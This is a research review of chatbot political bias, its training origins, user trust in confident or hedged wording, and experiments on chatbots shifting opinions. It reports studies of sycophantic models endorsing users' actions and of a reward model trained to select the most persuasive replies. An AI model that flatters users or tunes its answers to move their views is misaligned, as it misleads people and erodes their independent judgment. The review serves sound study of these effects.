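A model can also look moderate because its strong views cancel out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, asked 31 models to vote on bills from the United States Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Such a model could push users left in one conversation and right in the next, and an audit of its average position would miss both effects.

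The results also depended on the comparison group. On the main dimension that divides the parties in Congress, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Compared with voters, even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

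Some of the apparent extremity may come from the method. In the voter test, the models had to reply with a single word, such as "support" or "oppose", and were set to choose their most likely answer. A model that leans 51–49 towards an answer therefore looks as committed as one that leans 99–1. One of the paper's measures of inconsistency also counts anyone whose answers average out near the middle as inconsistent, whether they hold opposing convictions or answer at random. It scores each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and takes the variance, which always equals $1 - m^2$, where $m$ is the average score. The comparisons by topic are better evidence, though they also rely on one-word answers.

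Audits of longer texts can produce different results. For Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task and 107 Swedish political issues. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

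By contrast, Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes a Washington Post analysis in which most chatbots mainly gave arguments associated with the left. ChatGPT did so in 80% of its answers. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the political centre may differ between Sweden and the United States, and an article that covers both sides can still include more arguments for one of them.

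### Expert knowledge or lost diversity

Burn-Murdoch welcomes the pull to the centre because it brings people closer to expert opinion. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the word "technocratising" for this effect to an essay by the writer Dan Williams. The columnist Hanania (2026) develops the argument in UnHerd, saying that social media rewards sensational claims, whereas people pay for chatbots because they want accurate information. Hanania adds that chatbots have endless patience with conspiracy theorists and don't talk down to them. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never endorsed claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

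*Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that the same pull marginalises unorthodox opinions, including views that experts now reject but that may turn out to be right. The post also objects to the power this gives the companies, noting that the models' leanings seem to match their owners' preferences.

Hanania thinks companies can't push a model far from the evidence without making it useless. When Musk tried to build an "anti-woke" Grok, it began to imitate Nazi accounts, and he abandoned the attempt. Grok still leans further right than its competitors in Burn-Murdoch's audit. A company can apparently shift a model's politics moderately and keep it useful, and a moderate shift would be harder for users to notice.

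The favourable argument tends to treat the political centre and expert opinion as the same thing. The scientific consensus on climate change, for example, is not halfway between the positions of political parties. Experts have strong evidence on whether vaccines cause autism, so a chatbot that moves everyone towards their view reduces error. Economists can estimate the consequences of taxing the rich at different rates, but people who accept the same estimates may still disagree about how much to tax because they have different values, so a narrower range of opinion on that question could be a loss. Burn-Murdoch's results on conspiracy theories are therefore better evidence of alignment with experts than his results on policy.

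Even on factual questions, when expert consensus is wrong, chatbots that follow it will lead people to the same mistake and may discourage the few who would have noticed the error.

It is also hard to tell whether a model leans one way because the facts favour that side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that public reward models scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. Reward models trained only to recognise true statements did the same in 11 of 12 cases, even after the researchers removed the explicitly political content they had found in the training data. This could be because the left-leaning statements fitted the facts better or because their wording resembled that of the true statements in training, and the result doesn't show which.

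### Where the lean comes from

The political slant of a chatbot's answers could come from its original training text, the examples used in supervised training, preference tuning, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation). Company policy can influence all of these.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, traced the political lean to the training data. They used other language models to classify samples of Olmo 3 7B's training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. They also measured the stances of the documents and of the model on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The last column shows how closely the two sets of stances matched across those issues.

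| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Later, filtered training text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Supervised examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| DPO comparisons | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, so preference tuning cannot be the sole source of the lean. But the correlations can't show how much each stage contributed. The stances in all these datasets leaned the same way, so even if a model had learned its politics entirely from the main training text, its stances would still correlate strongly with those in the DPO data. Preference tuning also learns from the difference between winning and losing answers, which the share of left-leaning documents doesn't measure.

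Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and tuned models invented disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After tuning, six of the seven models had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The odds that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 would favour China rose from slightly below even to 18 to 1.

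With only seven models, six shifts in the expected direction could easily be due to chance. Base models may also have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Even Qwen's preference weakened when it explained its reasoning before answering, leaving its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. The two studies are compatible if training text sets the direction of a model's views on familiar policy issues and later training strengthens those views, but later training matters more for attitudes to countries.

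A lean that appears during preference tuning may not come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one favoured "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying base models, so a reward model can pass on values from its pretraining text as if they were human preferences.

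Instructions also affect which opinions a chatbot favours. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds that it would call China's conduct more justified fell from about 22:1 to 4:1. A company's system prompt could therefore hide much of a model's lean without removing it, or create a lean that training did not.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Bladon and Bent suggest testing copies of one model saved after each stage of training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used this approach to measure agreement with the user. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the effect of a user's stated view on the model's agreement rose from 19 to 42 points during DPO. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found almost no change in social stereotyping during the same stage in a small Olmo 2 model, whose overall bias score was 0.59 after supervised training and 0.60 after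 DPO. A training stage that changes one kind of bias may therefore have little effect on another.

Saved copies of a model from different training stages show when it starts to favour an opinion, but not why. For example, a model might support school uniforms in 55% of its answers as a base model, 62% after supervised training and 80% after preference tuning, with a system prompt then lowering the figure to 60%. The 18-point rise during preference tuning could come from raters who support uniforms, from a preference for confident wording if the confident answers happened to support uniforms, or from values the reward model inherited.

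To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the preference tuning from the same starting point and change one thing at a time. In one run, answers for and against uniforms would be worded equally confidently and win equally often. If support still rose to 80%, the raters' views on uniforms could not explain the increase. Another run would keep the original comparisons but build the reward model on a different base model. Every version would answer the same questions in prose, with and without the system prompt.

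*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses part of this design. It first trained models on supervised examples that were all Republican, evenly mixed or all Democratic. On the questions the training covered, the models' agreement with the Democratic side was 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 respectively, so supervised examples alone can give a model almost any default stance. Some of these models then went through DPO, reinforcement learning or both, in either order and with eleven different political mixtures. This can separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the opinions in the data. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could run the full comparison on those chatbots, because it requires the training data and saved copies of the models from each stage.

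## Experiments on how users respond to a chatbot's confidence

Confident wording can mislead the public only if users take it as a reason to believe an answer, and in experiments they mostly do. They also treat an unhedged answer almost as if the chatbot had claimed to be certain. The evidence is more mixed on whether chatbots make people surer of their own opinions.

### The Marvin game

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played a trivia game with a fictional AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about obscure capital cities, such as Palau's, so players had to judge his answers mostly by their wording. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 openings, such as "I'm certain it's", without the rest of the answer. For each opening, they chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later.

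Players relied on Marvin after 89% of emphatic openings, 86% of plain ones and 10% of hedged ones. A plain answer can therefore seem about as sure as an emphatic one, and training that only removes hedges could affect users almost as much as training that adds claims of certainty. Among milder phrases, 44% of players relied on "I think it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64% on "I believe it's".

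The gap between 86% and 10% probably overstates the effect of hedges in ordinary use. The players saw no answer or explanation that might have persuaded them, and they could look something up without penalty.

Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned the result after each round. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero.

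For one group, Marvin hedged every wrong answer and sounded sure of every right one. After about 20 rounds, these players had learned to use the wording almost perfectly, and they chose correctly 97% of the time overall. For the other two groups, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern and the last 30 all followed it.

| What went wrong in the first 20 rounds | Correct choices, first 20 rounds | Correct choices, last 30 rounds |
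|---|---|---|
| Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Marvin hedged five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered completely from the needless hedges but not from the confident mistakes. After the confident mistakes, they also relied on hedged answers more often (9% of the time, compared with 3%). If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, it would explain only about a third of their errors in those rounds. In the rest, they must have looked up answers that were right, presumably because they no longer trusted Marvin when it sounded sure.

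Confident mistakes can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence if users notice them. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out straight away that an answer was wrong, so they may keep trusting the chatbot. The experiment was also small, the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, and players' scores did not affect their pay.

### What users think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read 40 real chatbot answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares how well these estimates and the model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. As before, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

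| Model and type of question | Model's probabilities | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, academic multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but very little of it reached the users. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. That may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half the questions right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

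These results come from the 122 participants who read the models' usual explanations. The other 179 read versions that varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their trust rose with each step up in stated confidence. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them spot errors (0.54 for long explanations, 0.57 for a statement of confidence alone). If raters reward longer answers, tuning could therefore make users more trusting even if it doesn't change how the model expresses uncertainty.

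Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only users' estimates from cases where the two happened to agree. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the answers they doubted. They went along with the chatbot 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the chatbot on the same questions.

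### Hedges that lead people to check

A warning can be more useful to people who are free to look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

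| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% | not asked |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by 9 percentage points and reduced their agreement with the AI from 81% to 75%. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did as well as any group that used it, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

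Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges must have helped by making people more careful, apparently even about answers without hedges. In the first-person group, people were right on 44% of the questions where the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges.

The wording that helped most also made people less keen to use the system. A developer who tunes a chatbot on users' ratings could therefore end up removing that wording.

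### The cost of missing warnings

Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of a user's 100 questions correctly. The user checks only the answers the chatbot flags as doubtful, and checking always reveals the right answer.

| Chatbot's policy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers the user checks | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounds sure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Flags half its answers at random | 15 | 35 | 50 | 85 |
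| Flags answers it has low confidence in | 24 | 27 | 51 | 94 |
| Flags everything | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The third policy assumes that the chatbot's internal confidence separates right from wrong answers with a score of 0.79. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites this figure as the average for one method across 30 combinations of model and task. If the chatbot's confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 27 right answers in order to flag 24 of its 30 errors.

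The first chatbot, which always sounds sure, leaves the user with 30 false beliefs and no reason to doubt any of them. The third, which has informative flags, leaves only six. Its flags also make it more reasonable to trust the unflagged answers, because 88% of them are right. Someone who is 95% sure of every unflagged answer is overconfident by about 7 points with the third chatbot, compared with 25 points with the first.

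Real users won't check every answer the chatbot flags. If they check one in three, they make 17 checks and the third policy gives them 78 right answers instead of 94, which is still better than 70.

A chatbot could instead withhold its doubtful answers, but it would then withhold many correct ones too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the chatbot flags doubtful answers, users can still read them.

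### Whether people ignore hedges

If a cautious chatbot hedged every answer, as one objection predicts, its hedges wouldn't help users decide what to check. A user who followed them would check all 100 answers and would hardly need the chatbot. Marvin's players worked out what its wording meant within about 20 rounds, and people would probably learn just as fast to ignore a hedge that appeared on every answer. The objection is a good argument for making hedges track accuracy, but not for removing them.

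A stronger objection is that people ignore hedges even when the hedges are informative. The experiments above used models and wording from 2023 and 2024, and newer evidence suggests smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or wording that matched the chatbot's confidence. These had only a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw.

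The small size of the initial effect matters more than its disappearance once users knew the answer, since they no longer needed a warning by then. The effect may have been small partly because people disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. In eight interviews, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

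Unlike Warren and colleagues, who measured impressions, Kim and colleagues measured what people did. In their first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge could prompt someone to open another website without changing their opinion of the chatbot much.

### From trusting an answer to being sure of an opinion

People can trust a chatbot's answer without becoming more certain of their own views. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured whether people changed sides and how strongly they held their position. The 304 participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. The responses were brief or detailed, and expressed low, medium or high confidence.

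Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but reversed fewer opinions. Some doubt may make a message more persuasive to people who disagree with it, so a chatbot that doesn't hedge might be better at strengthening existing agreement than at changing the minds of people who disagree. When the AI expressed low confidence, people more often moved away from its position, in many cases because they had misread which side it was on.

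Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which using a chatbot raised people's confidence in their own ability without a matching rise in skill.

### Sycophancy and the feeling of being right

The clearest evidence that chatbots can affect people's certainty comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first showed that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments on conflicts between people, in which an AI either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

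| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −21% |
| Real conflict from the participant's life, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −10% |

The percentages are relative to the average rating in the group that received disapproval. In the live chat, for example, the average was about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after endorsement.

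Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly affected these ratings. People said they trusted the AI less than a human adviser, yet its replies affected them just as much. Removing a chatbot's friendly manner but not its tendency to agree would probably not solve the problem. Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so preference tuning on such ratings would favour endorsing replies.

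### When conversations make people less sure

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment on political opinions that appears to show the opposite. In the experiment, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The researchers told it to strengthen the participant's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken that view, or to talk about something nonpolitical. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it.

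Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appear to describe the same experiment. They report an average fall of about 4 percentage points after a three-round conversation, and say that 1,293 people took part in both waves. If it is the same experiment, a third of the original participants are missing from the later measurement, and the estimate of the lasting effect assumes that those who came back were similar to those who didn't.

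Other evidence suggests that opposing arguments can reduce certainty. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, factual counterarguments written by a language model weakened people's beliefs, and the effect was still there a week later.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Suppose people start out 60% sure of something, stay at 60% after an AI agrees with them, and fall to 56% after it disagrees. Researchers with a neutral group would correctly report that agreement had no effect and disagreement lowered confidence by 4 points. From the same data, researchers who compared only agreement with disagreement would correctly report that people were 4 points more confident after the AI agreed than after it disagreed.

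Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. Their results could therefore come from flattery making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. One point on their seven-point scale is 17% of the range, about four times the change in the political experiment. Comparing flattery with criticism can't explain a difference that large.

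The subject matter probably explains some of the rest. Someone describing a quarrel controls what the AI is told and may be unsure who was at fault. People have usually already heard the arguments for their own political views, so another supportive conversation adds little. Those who are very sure of their views also have little room to become surer.

Agreement from a chatbot can strengthen political attitudes. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured the voter's own presidential candidate strengthened the voter's initial attitudes in about six minutes of conversation. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a plan for a field experiment, cites 2025 work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more confident.

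If disagreement usually changes people's certainty more than agreement does, sycophantic tuning could affect certainty mainly by removing challenges that would have made people less sure. A chatbot that never disagrees might then leave society more certain than a franker one would, even if no conversation made anyone surer. Whether that is harmful depends on the belief, because a 4-point fall in confidence is an improvement for someone who is too sure of a false claim but a loss for someone who believes a true one.

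### The missing trial

No experiment described here varied a chatbot's hedging for longer than a single session. Those that followed people for weeks varied the arguments instead. It is therefore unknown whether months of unhedged answers make people more certain in general, or whether people learn to discount the confident tone.

A trial could answer this by giving thousands of people the same chatbot for six months and varying only how it hedges. One group would get the usual wording, a second would get hedges matched to the model's internal confidence, and a third would get the same number of hedges placed at random. The answers would otherwise be identical, including in length, since longer explanations raise trust on their own. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether informative hedges help users beyond making them generally more cautious, the effect that Kim and colleagues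 observed.

Researchers would measure certainty at the start, at the end and some months later. They would use factual questions with known answers to test whether calibration had improved, and questions of value, such as whether schools should require uniforms, to test whether confidence in facts had spread to opinions. The trial would have to be large, because effects on the public may be small. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability takes about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many.

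## Randomised experiments on whether chatbots change users' opinions

A chatbot could change people's opinions without changing how sure they are. Randomised experiments usually find that a single session is enough to change opinions, but many provide little evidence about preference tuning because the chatbots took sides for different reasons. Some leaned one way by default. In other experiments, researchers gave the model a bias without telling participants, or instructed it to change the participant's mind. Only the experiments on default leanings bear directly on ordinary preference tuning. The others show how much people's opinions change when researchers deliberately make a chatbot one-sided or persuasive.

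### A default lean in history summaries

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a default lean in short AI-generated summaries of American history affects readers' opinions. They recruited 1,912 people who roughly matched the American population and had them read about the 1919 general strike in Seattle and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

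Participants read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a "historian and teacher". For the slanted versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data and had it write from that perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate, so they differed in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

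| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of those given a deliberately liberal framing. This is the most direct evidence here that a political lean nobody requested can change readers' opinions, but the estimate is imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the 0.14 effect is about 0.13, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

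The default summaries also had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analysed them separately. Smaller samples could explain that, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. There can't be an overall effect if there is none in any group, so either the effect is real but too small to detect in each group, or the people who read the default summaries happened to be slightly more liberal to begin with. The researchers measured opinions only after people had read the summaries, so they could not compare people's answers with their earlier views.

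A difference from Wikipedia could also mean that Wikipedia leaned the other way. However, GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. The experiment doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed to the lean.

The choice of events probably mattered too. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that Karell had thought the experiment might well find no effect. Karell attributed the effect to the events being unfamiliar and expected none for the attacks of September 11, 2001, about which people already have firm views. If Karell is right, a chatbot's default lean has the most influence on subjects people know little about, which are also subjects they have good reason to ask a chatbot about.

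### Conversations without an instruction to persuade

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how chatbots influence users' opinions by default, with only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of them discussed a policy topic and the rest talked about travel.

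The researchers compared the chatbots' influence with the results of deliberative polls to judge whether it was good or bad. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers indicates how opinion would move if people had the time and information to think an issue through. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction, that is some evidence that its influence is good, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which side is right.

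The comparison covered 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as voting reform, energy, taxes and chatbots. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after people discussed them with a chatbot. This association was statistically significant for both the political and the AI questions, and it was absent among people who had talked about travel.

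About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 for the questions about AI. These averages ignore direction, so shifts in opposite directions add up rather than cancelling out, and small differences in how people answered the second time also count. The shift in a group's average view would be smaller.

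The results support a more favourable view of default influence than the worry behind this report, since chatbots may change people's opinions partly by informing them. But agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't prove this. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a chatbot could produce the same shift in another way, and that the experts who write the briefing materials also have to choose what to include. Deliberative polls also go out of date quickly as a standard for comparison. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

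They found no overall difference between the six models in their effects on opinion, even though users rated the conversations differently and GPT-5 scored low on most ratings. If the models do have similar effects, shifts in opinion among people who use different chatbots would not cancel out, and making a chatbot more enjoyable would not necessarily make it more influential. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences.

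Another experiment found almost no change in people's opinions. Wu, Caliskan and colleagues (2026) assigned 266 people to read fixed statements on controversial topics, talk to a standard chatbot, or talk to one that had personal information about them. The chatbots' positions changed more than the participants' did, which narrowed the gap between them. Participants and chatbots both changed more when the chatbot was personalised, and either was most likely to change position in exchanges where participants told personal stories.

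This result doesn't contradict the history experiment, because the sample was small. With about 89 people per group, a simple comparison between two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Measuring opinions beforehand made the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.14.

A chatbot can shift towards a user's views during a conversation, so an audit that records only its first answer may overstate the lean that users encounter.

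### Writing with a biased assistant

Researchers can deliberately make a model much more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this with a writing assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed, and a hidden instruction made the suggestions argue either for or against social media.

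When participants argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions followed them, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence to keep the model on its intended side. In the final version, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported that side. An ordinary assistant with a mild lean would probably follow the user's view more often.

In a later survey, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Few participants noticed the bias. Among those whose view matched the assistant's, 10% found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

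The effect of a milder bias can be roughly estimated. At most 6% of the full suggestions argued for the other side, so the imbalance was at least 80 percentage points. A model that split its suggestions 60–40 would have an imbalance of 20 points and, if the effect on opinion is proportional to the imbalance, would shift opinion by about 0.05 standard deviations. As calculated earlier, detecting a difference that small takes about 6,300 people in each group, so experiments of this size could easily miss it.

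*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The follow-up had two experiments, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote unaided.

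People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the content of the arguments can't explain the whole shift. Something about encountering them while writing must have added to it. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, adjust their opinions to match it, or recall the model's arguments more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

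About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them. Dolan writes that these people's opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci's words, as quoted in the article, may mean only that the average shift included them. The average would then be an intention-to-treat effect, which doesn't show whether the people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and saw a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Those who saw suggestions moved towards the model's position, while those who wrote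 unaided did not.

Some participants received a warning about the bias before they started, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Hedges on medical answers helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, but those people could look up the correct answer, whereas a warning that an argument is one-sided doesn't provide the writer with the opposing arguments.

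These experiments make it more plausible that people could adopt a model's bias without noticing. They don't show that ordinary writing assistants have this effect, because the researchers chose the direction and strength of the bias.

### A reward model trained to change minds

In the experiments with the largest effects, researchers told the chatbot to persuade users. Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of almost four points among Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, and more than two points among Harris supporters who talked to one that favoured Donald Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

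Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), trained a reward model on opinion change. In their three experiments, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, using a strategy such as storytelling or an appeal to the person's moral values. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

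Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model from 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the participant's opinion had moved. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

This procedure leaves the chatbot unchanged and shifts its replies much less than RLHF does. Choosing the best of 12 replies can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely. Under the earlier formula, training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of one reply over its rival by about a million if it wins 80% of comparisons between them. Full training against the same reward model might therefore have produced a more persuasive chatbot, unless the chatbot learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

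The table compares this method with the other things the researchers varied. The middle column gives the shift in opinion before each addition, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

| What the researchers added | Shift without it (points) | Further shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, Llama 3.1 | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Supervised training on persuasive conversations, Llama 3.1 | 7.3 | +0.26 |
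| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.59 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. The reward model increased persuasiveness by an average of 32% for the two Llama models and 6% for the commercial ones. Supervised training on persuasive conversations made no detectable difference.

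The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies varied less. If the scores of possible replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting replies with a reward model can therefore increase persuasiveness a lot when the replies differ widely in persuasiveness, but hardly at all when they are nearly the same. The loss of variety described earlier may offer some protection against this kind of selection, although it wouldn't prevent a developer from retraining the model.

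The experiment shows that a chatbot becomes more persuasive when its reward depends on changing opinions. Ordinary preference tuning would have the same effect only if raters favoured persuasive answers. They might, since people may well think a convincing answer is a good one, but the experiment didn't test this.

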